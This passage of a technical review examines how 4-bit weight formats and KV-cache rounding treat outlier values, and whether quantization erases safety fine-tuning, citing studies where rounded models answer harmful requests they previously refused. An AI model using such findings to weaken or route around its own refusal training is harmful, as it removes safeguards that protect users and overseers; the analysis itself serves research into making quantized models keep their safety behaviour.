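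Some of these differences in scale have no effect on what the model does. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) points out that multiplying the first layer of a simple two-layer network by any positive number and dividing the second by the same number leaves the output unchanged. In a Llama-type feed-forward block, this also works for a single row of the up matrix and the matching column of the down matrix. Such rescaling can make the pooled weights look more heavy-tailed without changing any of the model's replies.

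Large rows can also contribute very little to a model's predictions. Lifar and colleagues found two abnormally large rows in the gate and up matrices of layer 6 of Qwen3-8B, and two more in layer 16. Setting all of them to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by less than 0.01.

The cause of a heavy tail matters for the tail hypothesis because it determines whether a quantizer can remove the tail by setting a separate scale for each row. This works if the tail comes from differences between rows, but not if it comes from individual weights that are much larger than others in the same row.

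### Super weights

Some individual weights stand out, and a few, called super weights, are so important that removing just one ruins the whole model. Yu and colleagues discovered super weights and located them by looking for sudden spikes in the model's activations and tracing each spike to a weight in a down-projection matrix.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal test at the original positions in five models and confirmed the damage in all of them. Setting one of Mistral-7B's roughly 7 billion weights to zero cut its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, from 80.3% to 25.6%, about what guessing would give. Removing three weights from Llama-3-8B had the same effect. Removing two from OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13 to almost 48,000.

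Size alone did not identify these weights, since a weight can be among the largest in a model and still be dispensable. In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues instead zeroed the two largest weights in the down matrices, with no measurable effect. This was true even in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the largest weights, at 1.20, were bigger than those in OLMo-1B, at 0.83. The five models may still have super weights, because the activation method might have picked out different positions.

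They then fine-tuned only the largest weights of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, between 100 and 8,192 of them. Accuracy on ARC-Easy fell to roughly chance in every case. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in OLMo-1B's down matrices instead raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, but they ran this comparison only once. The paper describes the trained positions inconsistently, as the largest weights in one place and as the positions found from activation spikes in another. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for each OLMo model, so a set of 100 or more must consist mostly of large weights that are not super weights.

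Bingham's compression experiments also suggest that a small share of weights matters a great deal. Bingham rounded the weights of Mistral-7B to 128 levels shared by the whole model, and perplexity rose by more than a million percent. Keeping the 1% of weights with the largest rounding errors at their original values cut the rise to 0.03%. That 1% is about 70 million weights, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of a few super weights from that of a broader tail. Bingham also took the levels from a sample of at most 3 million weights, which was unlikely to include any particular outlier, so the quantizer did not truly minimize error over the full set.

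None of these experiments tested refusal. If a quantized model still works but refuses less often, the cause can't be that rounding destroyed any super weights, because that would have broken the model. A smaller error in a super weight might still weaken refusal before it visibly harmed anything else.

The failed fine-tuning is only weak evidence about where refusal training changes a model. It suggests that a model can't easily learn a new behaviour when only its largest weights are trained, but ordinary safety fine-tuning can change all the weights at once.

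### How heavy the tail is, and where

Ding's measurements cover 12 language models and treat each type of matrix separately, but they describe the body of the weight distribution rather than its tails. For each matrix, Ding discarded the largest and smallest 10% of absolute values and fitted a Weibull distribution to the rest. The Weibull shape parameter is about 1.20 for normally distributed weights and falls as the distribution spreads out. It would be about 1.15 for a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom.

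The median shape for feed-forward matrices was between 1.186 and 1.204 in every model. If their weights followed a Student-t distribution, it would have about 14 or more degrees of freedom. Mistral-7B is one of the 12 models, which casts doubt on the average of 1.66 degrees of freedom that Dotzel and colleagues report for it, since even 2 degrees of freedom would give a shape of about 1.05. Query and key matrices differed more from a normal distribution, by a median of 0.07, about as much as a Student-t with 4 degrees of freedom would. The size of this difference varied with the architecture.

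The great majority of weights in feed-forward matrices roughly follow a normal distribution, and value and output matrices are similar, with some exceptions. The tails in all three types are probably somewhat heavier than normal. If the logistic fits are about right, a matrix of 16.8 million weights has hundreds that are more than six standard deviations from the mean. Query and key matrices have even heavier tails in most of the newer measurements.

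Ding saw isolated outliers move far from the other weights during training, while the distribution of the other weights kept its shape. OLMo-1B's largest weight is 0.83, at least 40 times the standard deviation of 0.015 to 0.02 that Bingham gives as typical of language models. A normal or logistic distribution would not produce a weight that large, and a random sample of a million weights would usually miss it.

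The third link therefore holds in a limited form. Most matrices have a moderately heavy tail, and some models also have a few extreme weights, chiefly in the down matrices. All of these fits pooled whole matrices, so it is still unclear how much of the moderate tail would remain if each row had its own scale.

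## How the formats in use treat the largest weights

Few quantizers in use minimize average squared error over the weights, although the tail hypothesis assumes they do. The most common 4-bit formats split each matrix into small blocks and set each block's scale from its largest weight, which leaves that weight almost unchanged. Other methods minimize the error in a layer's output or mix the weights before rounding them.

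### Absmax scaling in one block

For a block of 64 neighbouring weights whose largest absolute value is M, absmax scaling sets the step to M/7 and rounds every weight to a whole number of steps, from −7 to 7. The file stores each of these numbers in 4 bits and the step in 16, which adds 16/64 = 0.25 bits per weight. This procedure does not minimize any error, because the largest weight alone sets the step for the whole block.

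Suppose the weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of 64 weights is typically about 2.6, which makes the step 2.6/7, or about 0.37. The largest weight is exactly seven steps, so rounding leaves it unchanged. Rounding changes every other weight by at most half a step, or 0.19. Weights within 0.19 of zero round to zero, and they make up about 15% of the block.

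Replacing one weight with an outlier of 10 increases the step to 1.43. The outlier rounds to exactly 10, but about 52% of the other 63 weights round to zero, and about 97% round to −1.43, 0 or 1.43. Their average squared error rises about fifteenfold, from 0.0115 to 0.17.

| Original weight | Rounded weight if M = 2.6 | Rounded weight if M = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.11 | 1.43 |
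| 2.0 | 1.86 | 1.43 |
| M | 2.6 | 10 |

Quantization damages the outlier's ordinary neighbours, contrary to the tail hypothesis, which assumes the outlier is harmed. *PolarQuant* (Vicentino, 2026) similarly criticises absmax scaling for wasting levels on rare large values and concentrating the errors in the centre of the distribution, where most values lie.

Blocks as bad as this one are rare, though. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 262,144 blocks of 64 weights. If the weights followed a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, about 830 would exceed 10 standard deviations, or about one for every 300 blocks. About 9,600 would exceed 6 standard deviations, or about one for every 27 blocks. When a block's largest weight is 6 standard deviations, a third of the other weights in the block round to zero. If the weights followed a logistic distribution, which has a lighter tail, only about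 one block in 400 would contain a weight beyond 6 standard deviations.

These figures also assume that large weights are scattered at random. If they cluster in rows whose weights have a wide spread, each block in those rows gets a larger step, and the errors stay the same relative to the weights.

### Clipping and the search for a better scale

Absmax scaling never clips a weight, but a format with a narrower range clips the largest weights, which causes the large errors on outlier weights that *QWHA* reports. The choice of scale therefore determines whether the large weights or their neighbours have the larger errors.

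Some programs try several candidate scales and keep the one with the least squared error. In the block with the outlier, this search would give a step of about 1.29 and a total squared error about 10% lower than with absmax scaling. The outlier would shrink only from 10 to 9.03, so even a minimum-error rule largely preserves it in a block this small.

Orr and colleagues found that replacing absmax scaling with a search for the scale that gives the smallest squared error can make a model worse, unless the search weights each error by the estimated sensitivity of the model's output. One possible reason is that errors on the largest weights do more harm than their squared size suggests. That would support the idea that large weights matter, although the experiment measured the model's predictions in general and not its refusals.

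### NF4 and the k-quants

NF4 (4-bit NormalFloat) combines absmax scaling with 16 levels between −1 and 1, which include an exact zero and lie closer together near zero. As Orr and colleagues explain, its designers chose the levels so that normally distributed weights would use each equally often, a choice that does not minimize squared error.

This spacing would represent the tail poorly if one scale covered the whole matrix, but absmax scaling places the level at 1 or −1 exactly on each block's largest weight. The largest errors then tend to fall on the next largest weights. The top two positive levels are 0.72 and 1, so in the ordinary block, where M is 2.6, a weight of 2.2 becomes 1.88. Small weights are represented more accurately than with even spacing. Only about 9% of the ordinary block rounds to zero, and about 33% of the block with the outlier does, compared with 52% under even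 spacing.

In tests on language models, Orr and colleagues found that NF4 performed about as well as 4-bit levels that follow the cube-root rule for a normal distribution, even though NF4 has a larger squared error. Once each block has its own scale, the exact placement of the levels seems to matter much less than in the classical theory.

Many GGUF files use the k-quants, a family of formats in llama.cpp. In the common 4-bit version, each block of 32 weights stores a step and a minimum. The 16 levels run upward from the minimum in equal steps, so the range doesn't have to be symmetric about zero. If a block has an outlier at 10 and its lowest weight is about −2, the step is about 0.8, compared with 1.43 for a symmetric range, and the ordinary weights keep more of their precision. To save space, the step and minimum take only 6 bits each, and every group of eight blocks shares two 16-bit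 numbers that scale them. The format uses 4.5 bits per weight in total.

The k-quants come closer than plain absmax scaling to a minimum-error quantizer, because the program tries about 20 step sizes for each block and keeps the one with the least weighted squared error. But the weighting favours large weights. Without calibration data, the error on each weight counts in proportion to the block's root-mean-square weight plus that weight's absolute value. In a block of 32 with one outlier ten times the size of a typical weight, an error on the outlier counts about four times as much as the same error on a typical neighbour. If users supply measurements from sample text, the weighting also depends on the size of each weight's inputs.

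A popular mixed version of this format also stores half of the value and down matrices at about 6.6 bits per weight. Super weights are in down matrices, so some of them get extra precision.

### Storing outliers separately

Another way to deal with an outlier is to store its value and position separately from the block. This helps preserve both the outlier and the remaining weights, which get a scale that suits them. In the example, removing the weight of 10 brings M back to about 2.6, and the share of ordinary weights that round to zero falls from 52% to 15%.

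*QMC* (Pandey, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a research design for small devices. It ranks the weights in each matrix by absolute value, stores a fixed share of the largest at 5 bits, and rounds the rest more coarsely. It chooses each group's scale to minimize expected squared error, which for the smaller weights includes errors from the memory chip.

On Hymba, a model with 1.5 billion weights, perplexity rose from 11.9 to 49.1 after plain rounding to 4 bits. When outliers were stored separately, it was between 12.5 and 13.3, depending on the type of memory, even though the average was about 3.6 bits per weight. Plain rounding used one scale per channel and did not search for a better one, so the separate storage may not account for the whole gain.

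This method protects the largest weights on the assumption that they are the important ones. Pandey and colleagues justify that assumption by the model's general accuracy, not by any test of refusal.

### GPTQ and AWQ look at the inputs

GPTQ minimizes the error in a layer's output. It runs sample text through the model, records the layer's inputs X, and looks for rounded weights Ŵ that make

‖WX − ŴX‖²

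small, where W is the original matrix. It rounds the matrix one column at a time. After each column, it adjusts the columns it hasn't rounded yet so that they offset the error.

Suppose two inputs are nearly always equal, both of their weights are 0.4, and the quantization step is 1. Rounding each weight to the nearest level gives 0 for both, so the output is too low by 0.8 times the input. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0, adds the missing 0.4 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.8 to 1. The output is then too high by 0.2 times the input, a smaller error, although the total squared error in the weights rises from 0.32 to 0.52.

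A model quantized this way can therefore have larger weight errors than one quantized by plain rounding and still behave more like the original. The calculation depends on how large a weight's inputs are and whether other weights can compensate for its error, not directly on the weight's size.

The range of the levels usually comes from the extreme weights in each row or block, so most large weights fall within it. But if the program fixes the range first, a later correction can push a weight outside it, and rounding then clips that weight.

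Activation-aware weight quantization (AWQ) starts from the observation, summarized by Vicentino, that a small fraction of input channels affects the output far more than the rest because their activations are large. AWQ multiplies the weights of such a channel by a factor *s* before rounding and divides the channel's inputs by *s*. The two changes cancel, except that the division also shrinks the rounding error by a factor of *s*.

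In the ordinary block, where the step is 0.37, a weight of 0.5 rounds to 0.37, an error of 0.13. With *s* = 2, AWQ doubles it to 1.0 and rounds that to 1.11. AWQ also halves the input, so the result is equivalent to a weight of 0.56, and the error falls to 0.06.

Doubling a weight of 2.0 is less attractive, because the resulting 4.0 becomes the largest value in the block and increases the step from 0.37 to 0.57 for every other weight. AWQ therefore has to balance protecting some channels against adding error to their neighbours. It tries a range of scaling factors and keeps those that give the least output error on the sample text.

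The tail hypothesis doesn't apply to either method, because neither minimizes average error in the weights. But both depend on sample text, and if that text is harmless, they may give little importance to errors that matter mainly for refusal.

### Rotating the weights before rounding

Rotating the weights can remove outliers without storing them separately. Vicentino's program divides a matrix into blocks of 128 weights and scales each block to the same length (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). It then rotates each block by multiplying it by a Walsh–Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all equal apart from their signs. Each new value is a constant times a sum of all 128 weights, with a different pattern of signs for each value. Sums of many terms tend towards a normal distribution, so the program can round the new values to the Lloyd-Max levels for that distribution. It recovers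 the weights by multiplying by the same matrix again, which reverses the mixing, and restoring each block's original length.

In the 64-weight example, an outlier of 10 adds or subtracts 10/√64 = 1.25 in each of the 64 mixed values, so none of them stands out. Reversing the mixing spreads the rounding errors roughly evenly over the block, so the restored outlier has a typical error of about 0.15.

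The table compares 4-bit methods on that block. The method in the first row uses a fixed set of levels for a whole matrix of normally distributed weights.

| Method | Error on the outlier of 10 | Average squared error on the other 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd-Max levels, one scale per matrix | 7.27 | 0.0095 |
| Absmax scaling, even levels | 0 | 0.17 |
| NF4 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Outlier stored separately, absmax scaling for the rest | almost 0 | 0.0115 |
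| Rotation, then Lloyd-Max levels | about 0.15 | 0.022 |

Only the quantizer in the first row behaves as the tail hypothesis requires. The quantizer with rotation also uses Lloyd-Max levels, but it applies them to values that no longer have a tail, and the largest weight loses less than 2% of its size.

Vicentino tested the method's two parts, rotation and Lloyd-Max levels, separately on Qwen3.5-9B at 5 bits. Absmax scaling raised perplexity from the original model's 6.37 to 6.90. Rotation alone brought it down to 6.40, Lloyd-Max levels alone left it at 6.91, and the combination reached 6.39. In this test, removing the outliers by rotation eliminated nearly all of the increase, and the minimum-error levels made very little difference.

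However, the absmax baseline looks unusually weak. A standard program for 4-bit absmax scaling scored 6.68 on the same model, better than the 5-bit baseline, and NF4 scored about 6.7. The advantage of rotation over a well-made absmax quantizer may therefore be much smaller than in this comparison. The results also cover only one model.

### Why unequal precision works

Orr and colleagues compared the main designs under the same conditions by measuring how much each changes the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B. Their measure, KL divergence, is zero if the quantized model gives every possible next word the same probability as the original, and grows as the probabilities diverge. The table shows KL divergence and accuracy on the ARC-Easy science questions at about 3 bits per weight. RMS scaling sets the scale from the root mean square of the weights, so it can clip large ones.

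| Format | Bits per weight | KL divergence | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16 | 0.001 | 90.0% |
| RMS scaling, whole matrix | 3.00 | 9.115 | 27.2% |
| Absmax scaling, whole matrix | 3.00 | 4.577 | 24.6% |
| Absmax scaling, blocks | 3.25 | 1.264 | 33.0% |
| Absmax scaling, channels | 3.00 | 1.075 | 37.5% |
| RMS scaling, 0.1% of weights stored separately | 3.05 | 0.503 | 71.6% |
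| RMS scaling, lossless compression | 3.00 | 0.205 | 84.4% |

RMS scaling over a whole matrix, with a fixed number of bits for every weight, is the closest of these formats to the quantizer in the tail hypothesis, and it performed by far the worst. Storing the largest 0.1% of weights separately reduced the divergence about eighteenfold and added only 0.05 bits per weight. This is good evidence that misrepresenting a language model's largest weights degrades the model badly.

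The result with RMS scaling alone doesn't explain a selective loss of refusals, because the model answered the science questions at about chance level. Most quantized copies that still work use formats that preserve large weights more accurately.

The successful formats, according to Orr and colleagues, all give some weights more bits than others. A fixed-length code gives each weight the same number of bits. Block scaling effectively gives the 16 bits of the scale to the block's largest weight, and only about 3 bits to each of the others. Separate storage uses about 50 bits for each outlier, to record its value and position. Lossless compression varies the number of bits explicitly, by giving rare values longer codes.

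A simulation supports this account. Orr and colleagues drew independent values from a single distribution and divided them into blocks, which differed only by chance. Block absmax scaling still beat the best fixed-length levels, so its advantage can't come only from adapting to local differences in scale. When they added lossless compression to both, the advantage disappeared. They concede that the exact mechanism is unclear.

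The same comparison shows that a quantized model can match the original's predictions fairly closely on average and still lose an entire ability. After quantization-aware training, the model with RMS scaling over whole matrices had a KL divergence of only 0.169 from the original, but its accuracy on ARC-Easy remained at 27.2%.

### Outliers and refusal in the key-value cache

If an outlier makes rounding less accurate for the values that share its scale, this might also affect refusal. The most direct evidence comes from activations rather than weights. While a model writes a reply, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This key-value cache can take up a lot of memory in long conversations, and some servers round the numbers in it to save space.

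Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, rounded the KV cache and left the weights at 16 bits. They counted the harmful requests that a model had refused before the rounding but answered after it. In some models, a few channels of the cache have a much wider range than the others. If all channels in a layer share one scale, these outlier channels make the rounding step large, and the other channels lose most of their precision, just as ordinary weights do when they share a scale with an outlier.

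In one test, rounding only the first layer of Qwen-2.5-7B's cache to 3 bits, with one scale for all channels, led the model to answer 68.8% of the 48 requests it had previously refused. Giving each channel its own scale cut this to 31.2%. Rounding all but the outlier channels gave 50.0%, compared with 6.2% for rounding a random 5% of channels.

Xu and colleagues take the last two figures as evidence that it matters which channels are rounded, not only how many. But the comparison isn't fair, because the first group contains about nineteen times as many channels as the second. The better comparison is with the outlier channels, which also make up 5%. Rounding only those turned 31.2% of refusals into answers, five times the figure for random channels.

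A larger test on the same layer, with 515 refused requests, had a similar result. Rounding the non-outlier channels led the model to answer 75.1% of the requests, compared with 16.1% for the outlier channels and none for a random 5% of channels. Rounding the half of the channels with the smallest values also had no effect, while rounding a random half led the model to answer 49.3%. So rounding outside the outlier channels does cause damage, but the damage doesn't seem to come from the smallest values.

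Qwen is also a poor example of a specific loss of safety, because its lost refusals may just be part of a general breakdown. When Xu and colleagues rounded its whole cache to 6 bits, perplexity rose 1,803-fold, and the share of prompts on which it followed all formatting instructions fell from 69.5% to 16.8%.

Rounding Mistral-7B's whole cache to 4 bits raised perplexity by only 3%, but the model then answered 15.2% of the requests it had previously refused. In the layer where rounding did the most harm, using 3 bits with a shared scale led the model to answer 22.3% of those requests, and giving each channel its own scale reduced this to 6.7%. Both cases used the same layer and number of bits, so the shared scale caused most of the harm in that layer.

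Smaller groups helped some models much more than others. With one scale for every 64 channels, the share of lost refusals fell from 92.0% to 2.7% in Gemma-2-9B at 2 bits and from 15.2% to 7.3% in Mistral-7B at 4 bits, but only from 90.3% to 88.2% in Qwen-2.5-7B at 4 bits. Keeping the cache of Qwen's first two layers at 16 bits reduced the share to 1.9%.

These experiments make it plausible that an outlier can weaken refusal by reducing the precision of other values, even when the outlier itself remains nearly intact. An outlier weight under block scaling reduces precision in the same way, but it affects only the few dozen weights that share its block, whereas an outlier channel in the cache can affect a whole layer for every token.

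## Which weights fine-tuning changes, and whether rounding erases the change

Rounding a model to 4 bits typically moves its weights about a hundred times as far as preference training did. Rounding still doesn't erase most updates, because a change much smaller than the rounding step can survive on average across many weights. If it did erase the update, the model would return roughly to its state before safety training, which would explain lost refusals without the tail hypothesis, since large weights wouldn't need to matter. This explanation does hold in one well-documented case, where the weights involved are small.

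### How far training moves the weights

*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) compares checkpoints from before and after each training stage of several open models. The relative size of an update is the square root of the sum of squared weight changes, divided by the square root of the sum of squared weights. An update with a relative size of 0.001 changes a weight of 0.02 by about 0.00002.

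| Training stage | Relative size of the update | Effect on outputs, as a multiple of a random change of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | 0.37–0.38 | 0.8–0.95 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.15–0.16 | 5.4–5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 0.0005–0.0015 | 388–1,508 |
| DPO | 0.0004–0.0014 | 378–22,570 |

Both supervised stages come from one model, Olmo-3-7B, and other supervised runs can change the weights less. In Shiromani's own 600-step supervised runs on a small Qwen model, the final update had a relative size between 0.001 and 0.04, depending on the learning rate. A short round of safety fine-tuning might also produce a relative update much smaller than 0.15.

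Absmax scaling in the ordinary block, where the weights have variance 1, gives an average squared rounding error of 0.0115, which corresponds to a relative size of about 0.11. This is slightly smaller than the relative size of the supervised updates but 75 to 280 times that of the DPO updates.

### Why a tiny update can have a large effect

Shiromani calls the last column of the table leverage. Let Δ be the weight update, and let JΔ be the change it causes in the model's scores for each possible next token. For a small update, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

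KL ≈ ½ Var(JΔ)

where Var is the variance across tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Only differences between scores count, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Shiromani averaged this quantity over about 51,000 tokens of web, chat, maths and code text, and divided it by the average for random updates of the same size. KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the scores, so a leverage of 10,000 means that the scores move about 100 times as far.

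High leverage could arise because training changes the weights to which the output is most sensitive, or because many small changes push the output in the same direction. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of 4,096 inputs, each either 1 or −1. If training changes every weight by 0.00001 in the direction of its input's sign, the output rises by 0.041. If the signs of the changes are random, they mostly cancel, and the output typically moves by 0.00064. The squared ratio of these two movements is 4,096, even though all the weights are equally important.

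Shiromani tested how much of the effect comes from the sizes and positions of the weight changes by keeping both and randomizing each change's sign. The real DPO update of Tülu-3-8B had 9,844 times the effect of these scrambled versions and 22,570 times the effect of fully random changes. The sizes and positions therefore contributed a factor of only about 2.3, and the way the changes combined contributed the rest. Across all the post-training stages, the factor from size and position was never more than about 4.

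This result also sets a minimum on the number of weights responsible. If an update changes *n* weights, coordinating their signs can multiply its effect by at most *n*, so at least 9,844 weights must have contributed to the effect of the Tülu-3 update. A handful of super weights can't account for it, but a broad tail of many thousands of weights could.

DPO has more leverage than supervised training partly because it moves the weights less, and leverage falls as the weights move further. In the small Qwen model, DPO had only two to four times the leverage of supervised training when both updates had a relative size of about 0.001. Leverage also depends on the training recipe. For one OLMo-2 model, a plain version of DPO had about a fifth of the leverage of the developer's version. All of these figures describe predictions on ordinary text, and an update's effect on refusals could be larger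 or smaller.

### Which stored weights change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the stored weights unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning.

Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, object to this fixed tolerance because a very small weight can double while changing by less than that. Using a test equivalent to exact equality, they found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while supervised training left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. The choice of test made only a modest difference for Tülu-3-8B's DPO stage.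 Mukherjee and colleagues report that 81.4% of weights were unchanged, and Shiromani, who counted identical weights, reports 76%.

Fine-tuning changed a similar share of the weights in nearly every matrix of the model, except for the layer normalization weights, which rescale activations and hardly changed. The updates were also almost full-rank, so a sum of a few rank-one matrices could not reproduce them exactly.

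Within each matrix, the positions of the changed weights are not random. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that both runs changed by the number that at least one changed. In one middle layer, this ratio averaged 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 for randomly placed changes. The changes formed stripes along certain rows and columns.

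The changes also fell on small weights more often than chance would predict, and less often on what Zhu and colleagues call principal weights. These are the positions with the largest absolute values after a matrix is reduced to its strongest patterns, so a principal weight is not always large in the original matrix.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether these preferences matter by training a model with 1.5 billion weights on maths problems while freezing different groups of weights. The table gives the model's average accuracy on four maths tests.

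| Weights that could change | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Small or non-principal | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random selection | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |
| Small | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |

Freezing the weights that were both principal and not small barely lowered performance after 500 steps. But freezing a random 26% lowered it by only 1.7 points, so a run can come close to full training without a carefully chosen set of weights. Principal and non-principal weights rank in the same order at both run lengths, but the gap is under 2 points and the paper gives one result per setting. This is reasonable evidence that reinforcement learning can work without changing the large weights, and weaker evidence that it works better that way.

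### How 16-bit storage hides changes to large weights

Much of this pattern comes from the number format. Most open models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that divides the interval between each power of two and the next into 128 equal parts. Neighbouring values between 2^e and 2^(e+1) are therefore 2^(e−7) apart. A change smaller than half that distance, 2^(e−8), rounds back to the old value. The spacing is wider for larger weights, so it takes a larger change to alter their stored values.

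Language models are usually trained with a version of the Adam optimizer, which rescales the gradients so that each weight moves by about the learning rate η at every step, whatever the weight's size. If the weights are rounded to bf16 after each step, a weight with magnitude between 2^e and 2^(e+1) stops moving when 2^(e−8) is greater than η. The cutoff in magnitude is therefore the first power of two above 256η, which lies between 256η and 512η.

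With a learning rate of 0.00001, the cutoff is 2^−8, or about 0.0039. Near a weight of 0.02, bf16 values are 0.00012 apart, so a step of 0.00001 is rounded away. A thousand such steps in the same direction would add up to 0.01, but the weight stays at 0.02 because each step is rounded away separately. Near 0.003, the values are only 0.000015 apart, and the same step moves the weight to the next value.

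Training programs can avoid this by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights, in which small steps accumulate, but many don't. When Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 600 steps without such a copy, 99% of the weights never changed at a learning rate of 0.0000005, about 90% at 0.000005, and 36% to 46% at 0.00005. With the 32-bit copy, nearly all the weights changed.

Keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights during training doesn't entirely prevent rounding from erasing small changes, because developers usually release the finished model in bf16. Shiromani reran the DPO stage of OLMo-2-1B twice with 32-bit weights and rounded the results to bf16. After rounding, 47.8% and 47.9% of the weights were identical to their starting values, compared with 47.9% in the official release. The close match suggests many of the weights that look unchanged in the official release had moved slightly during training.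 Rounding away these small changes altered the update's leverage by only about 3%.

Zhu and colleagues accept that bf16 makes updates look sparser than they are, and they show that most of the sparsity disappears at a higher learning rate. They argue that bf16 amplifies a real tendency for updates to fall in certain positions, since their training program already keeps important quantities in 32 bits. To test this, they rotated or reordered the weights of some layers without changing the model's outputs. In those layers, the overlap between the updated positions and those from a normal run fell to chance.

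However, rotating a matrix also changes which of its weights are small, and reordering it moves them to other positions. Storage in bf16 would then make changes visible in different places even if training had no tendency to change particular weights. The stripes may well reflect a real tendency to change certain rows and columns, but the number format alone would produce the apparent avoidance of large weights. It would also produce an apparent avoidance of the layer normalization weights, which are typically much larger than the weights in the matrices.

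Rounding is especially likely to erase changes to outlier weights. Near 0.83, the size of the largest weight in OLMo-1B, bf16 values are 0.0039 apart, so any change below about 0.002 is lost in the released file. The OLMo-2 DPO recipe takes 2,955 steps at a learning rate that peaks at 0.0000025 and then declines. Even if every step moved a weight in the same direction, the total change would be only about 0.004. An outlier this large would almost always have the same stored value after such a stage.

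A long supervised stage can change large weights more easily. In Olmo-3-7B, supervised training changed about 99% of the stored weights. Most of the runs described so far trained models on maths, code or general helpfulness, so refusal training could still tend to change different weights. Refusal could also depend on a large weight that safety training never changed.

### Why small updates survive rounding

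Suppose a quantizer has a step of 0.01 and fine-tuning adds 0.0001 to every weight. Most weights still round to the same level, but a weight less than 0.0001 below a rounding boundary now rounds to the next level, which is 0.01 higher. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, about 1% of them move up a level. The average rounded weight therefore rises by about 0.0001, the same amount that fine-tuning added.

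Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, give the general result, which comes from signal processing in the 1960s. For a step *s* and a smaller update δ, the change in a rounded weight has

mean = δ, variance = *s*|δ| − δ²

The result assumes that a weight's position in its cell is random and unrelated to its update. In the example, the change in a single weight after rounding has a standard deviation of about 0.001, ten times the update, so it is mostly noise. The noise shrinks relative to the signal when many weights contribute to one output. Suppose 4,096 weights each change by 0.0001, with the same sign as their inputs, and each input has magnitude 1. Without rounding, the output would rise by 0.41. With rounding, about 41 of the weights cross a boundary, and the output still rises by 0.41 on average, with a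 standard deviation of 0.064.

A technique called DARE, which people use when they merge fine-tuned models, provides an indirect test of this reasoning. It keeps each weight change with probability *p*, discards the others, and divides the changes it keeps by *p*. At *p* = 0.01 it discards 99% of the changes and makes the rest 100 times as large, just as rounding does in the example. Shiromani shows that the resulting damage, as a share of the KL divergence that the full update causes, should be about

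(1 − *p*)/(*p*·L)

where L is the update's effect relative to the same changes with random signs. For a reinforcement learning update in OLMo-2-1B, L was 474, which gives a predicted damage of 21% at *p* = 0.01. The measured damage was 22%. Almost all of the individual changes had gone, but most of their combined effect remained.

Real 4-bit rounding of a DPO update is harsher than this. In the ordinary block, the rounding step is about 0.37 times the standard deviation of the weights, while the OLMo-2-1B DPO update is about 0.00085 times as large as a typical weight, so only about one weight in 430 would cross a rounding boundary. By the same formula, the damage would be about 43% of the update's effect. For Tülu-3-8B, whose DPO update is about the same size but better coordinated, it would be only 4.5%. These rough estimates treat all the weight changes in a model as equal, but they suggest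 that rounding damages such updates without erasing them.

Yuan and Yuan trained four layers of a Qwen model with 27 billion weights to forget some information. They then compared the rounded weights from before and after training to measure how much of the change remained in its original direction. When training had changed 72% of the weights in those layers, at least 99.5% of the change survived 4-bit rounding.

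A fine-tuning update can survive rounding even if the model behaves differently, because rounding also adds a much larger error that is almost the same with or without fine-tuning. A rough measure of a weight change's effect on the outputs is the square of its relative size multiplied by its leverage. This is 0.0115 for an error of relative size 0.11 in a random direction, and between 0.0005 and 0.016 for the DPO updates that Shiromani measured. Rounding could therefore change the model's predictions as much as DPO did, or considerably more, while leaving the DPO update mostly in place. The comparison is approximate, because the formula is accurate for small changes and real rounding errors are not entirely random. But it suggests a plausible way for a model to lose refusals even when the weight changes from safety training survive.

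### When rounding does erase an update

The averaging argument fails if all the changed weights lie well inside one cell. Suppose the zero cell runs from −0.005 to 0.005, and training changes only weights between −0.0039 and 0.0039 and keeps them in that range. Every changed weight still rounds to zero. If the step also stays the same, rounding produces the same model before and after training.

Training entirely in bf16 limits the update to small weights. At a learning rate of 0.00001, weights above about 0.0039 in magnitude never change, and smaller weights can't grow past that value because they would stop changing once they reached it. Whether quantization then erases the update depends on the width of the zero cell, the range of values that quantization rounds to zero.

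The 4-bit format FP4, an alternative to NF4 in the same software, has an unusually wide gap near zero. In a block whose largest weight is 0.05, its levels closest to zero are 0 and ±0.00026, and the next are ±0.0083. FP4 therefore rounds every weight within about 0.0043 of zero to practically zero, which covers the whole range in which weights can move. NF4 rounds weights to zero only if they are within about 0.002 of it, so more of the changes can cross a rounding boundary.

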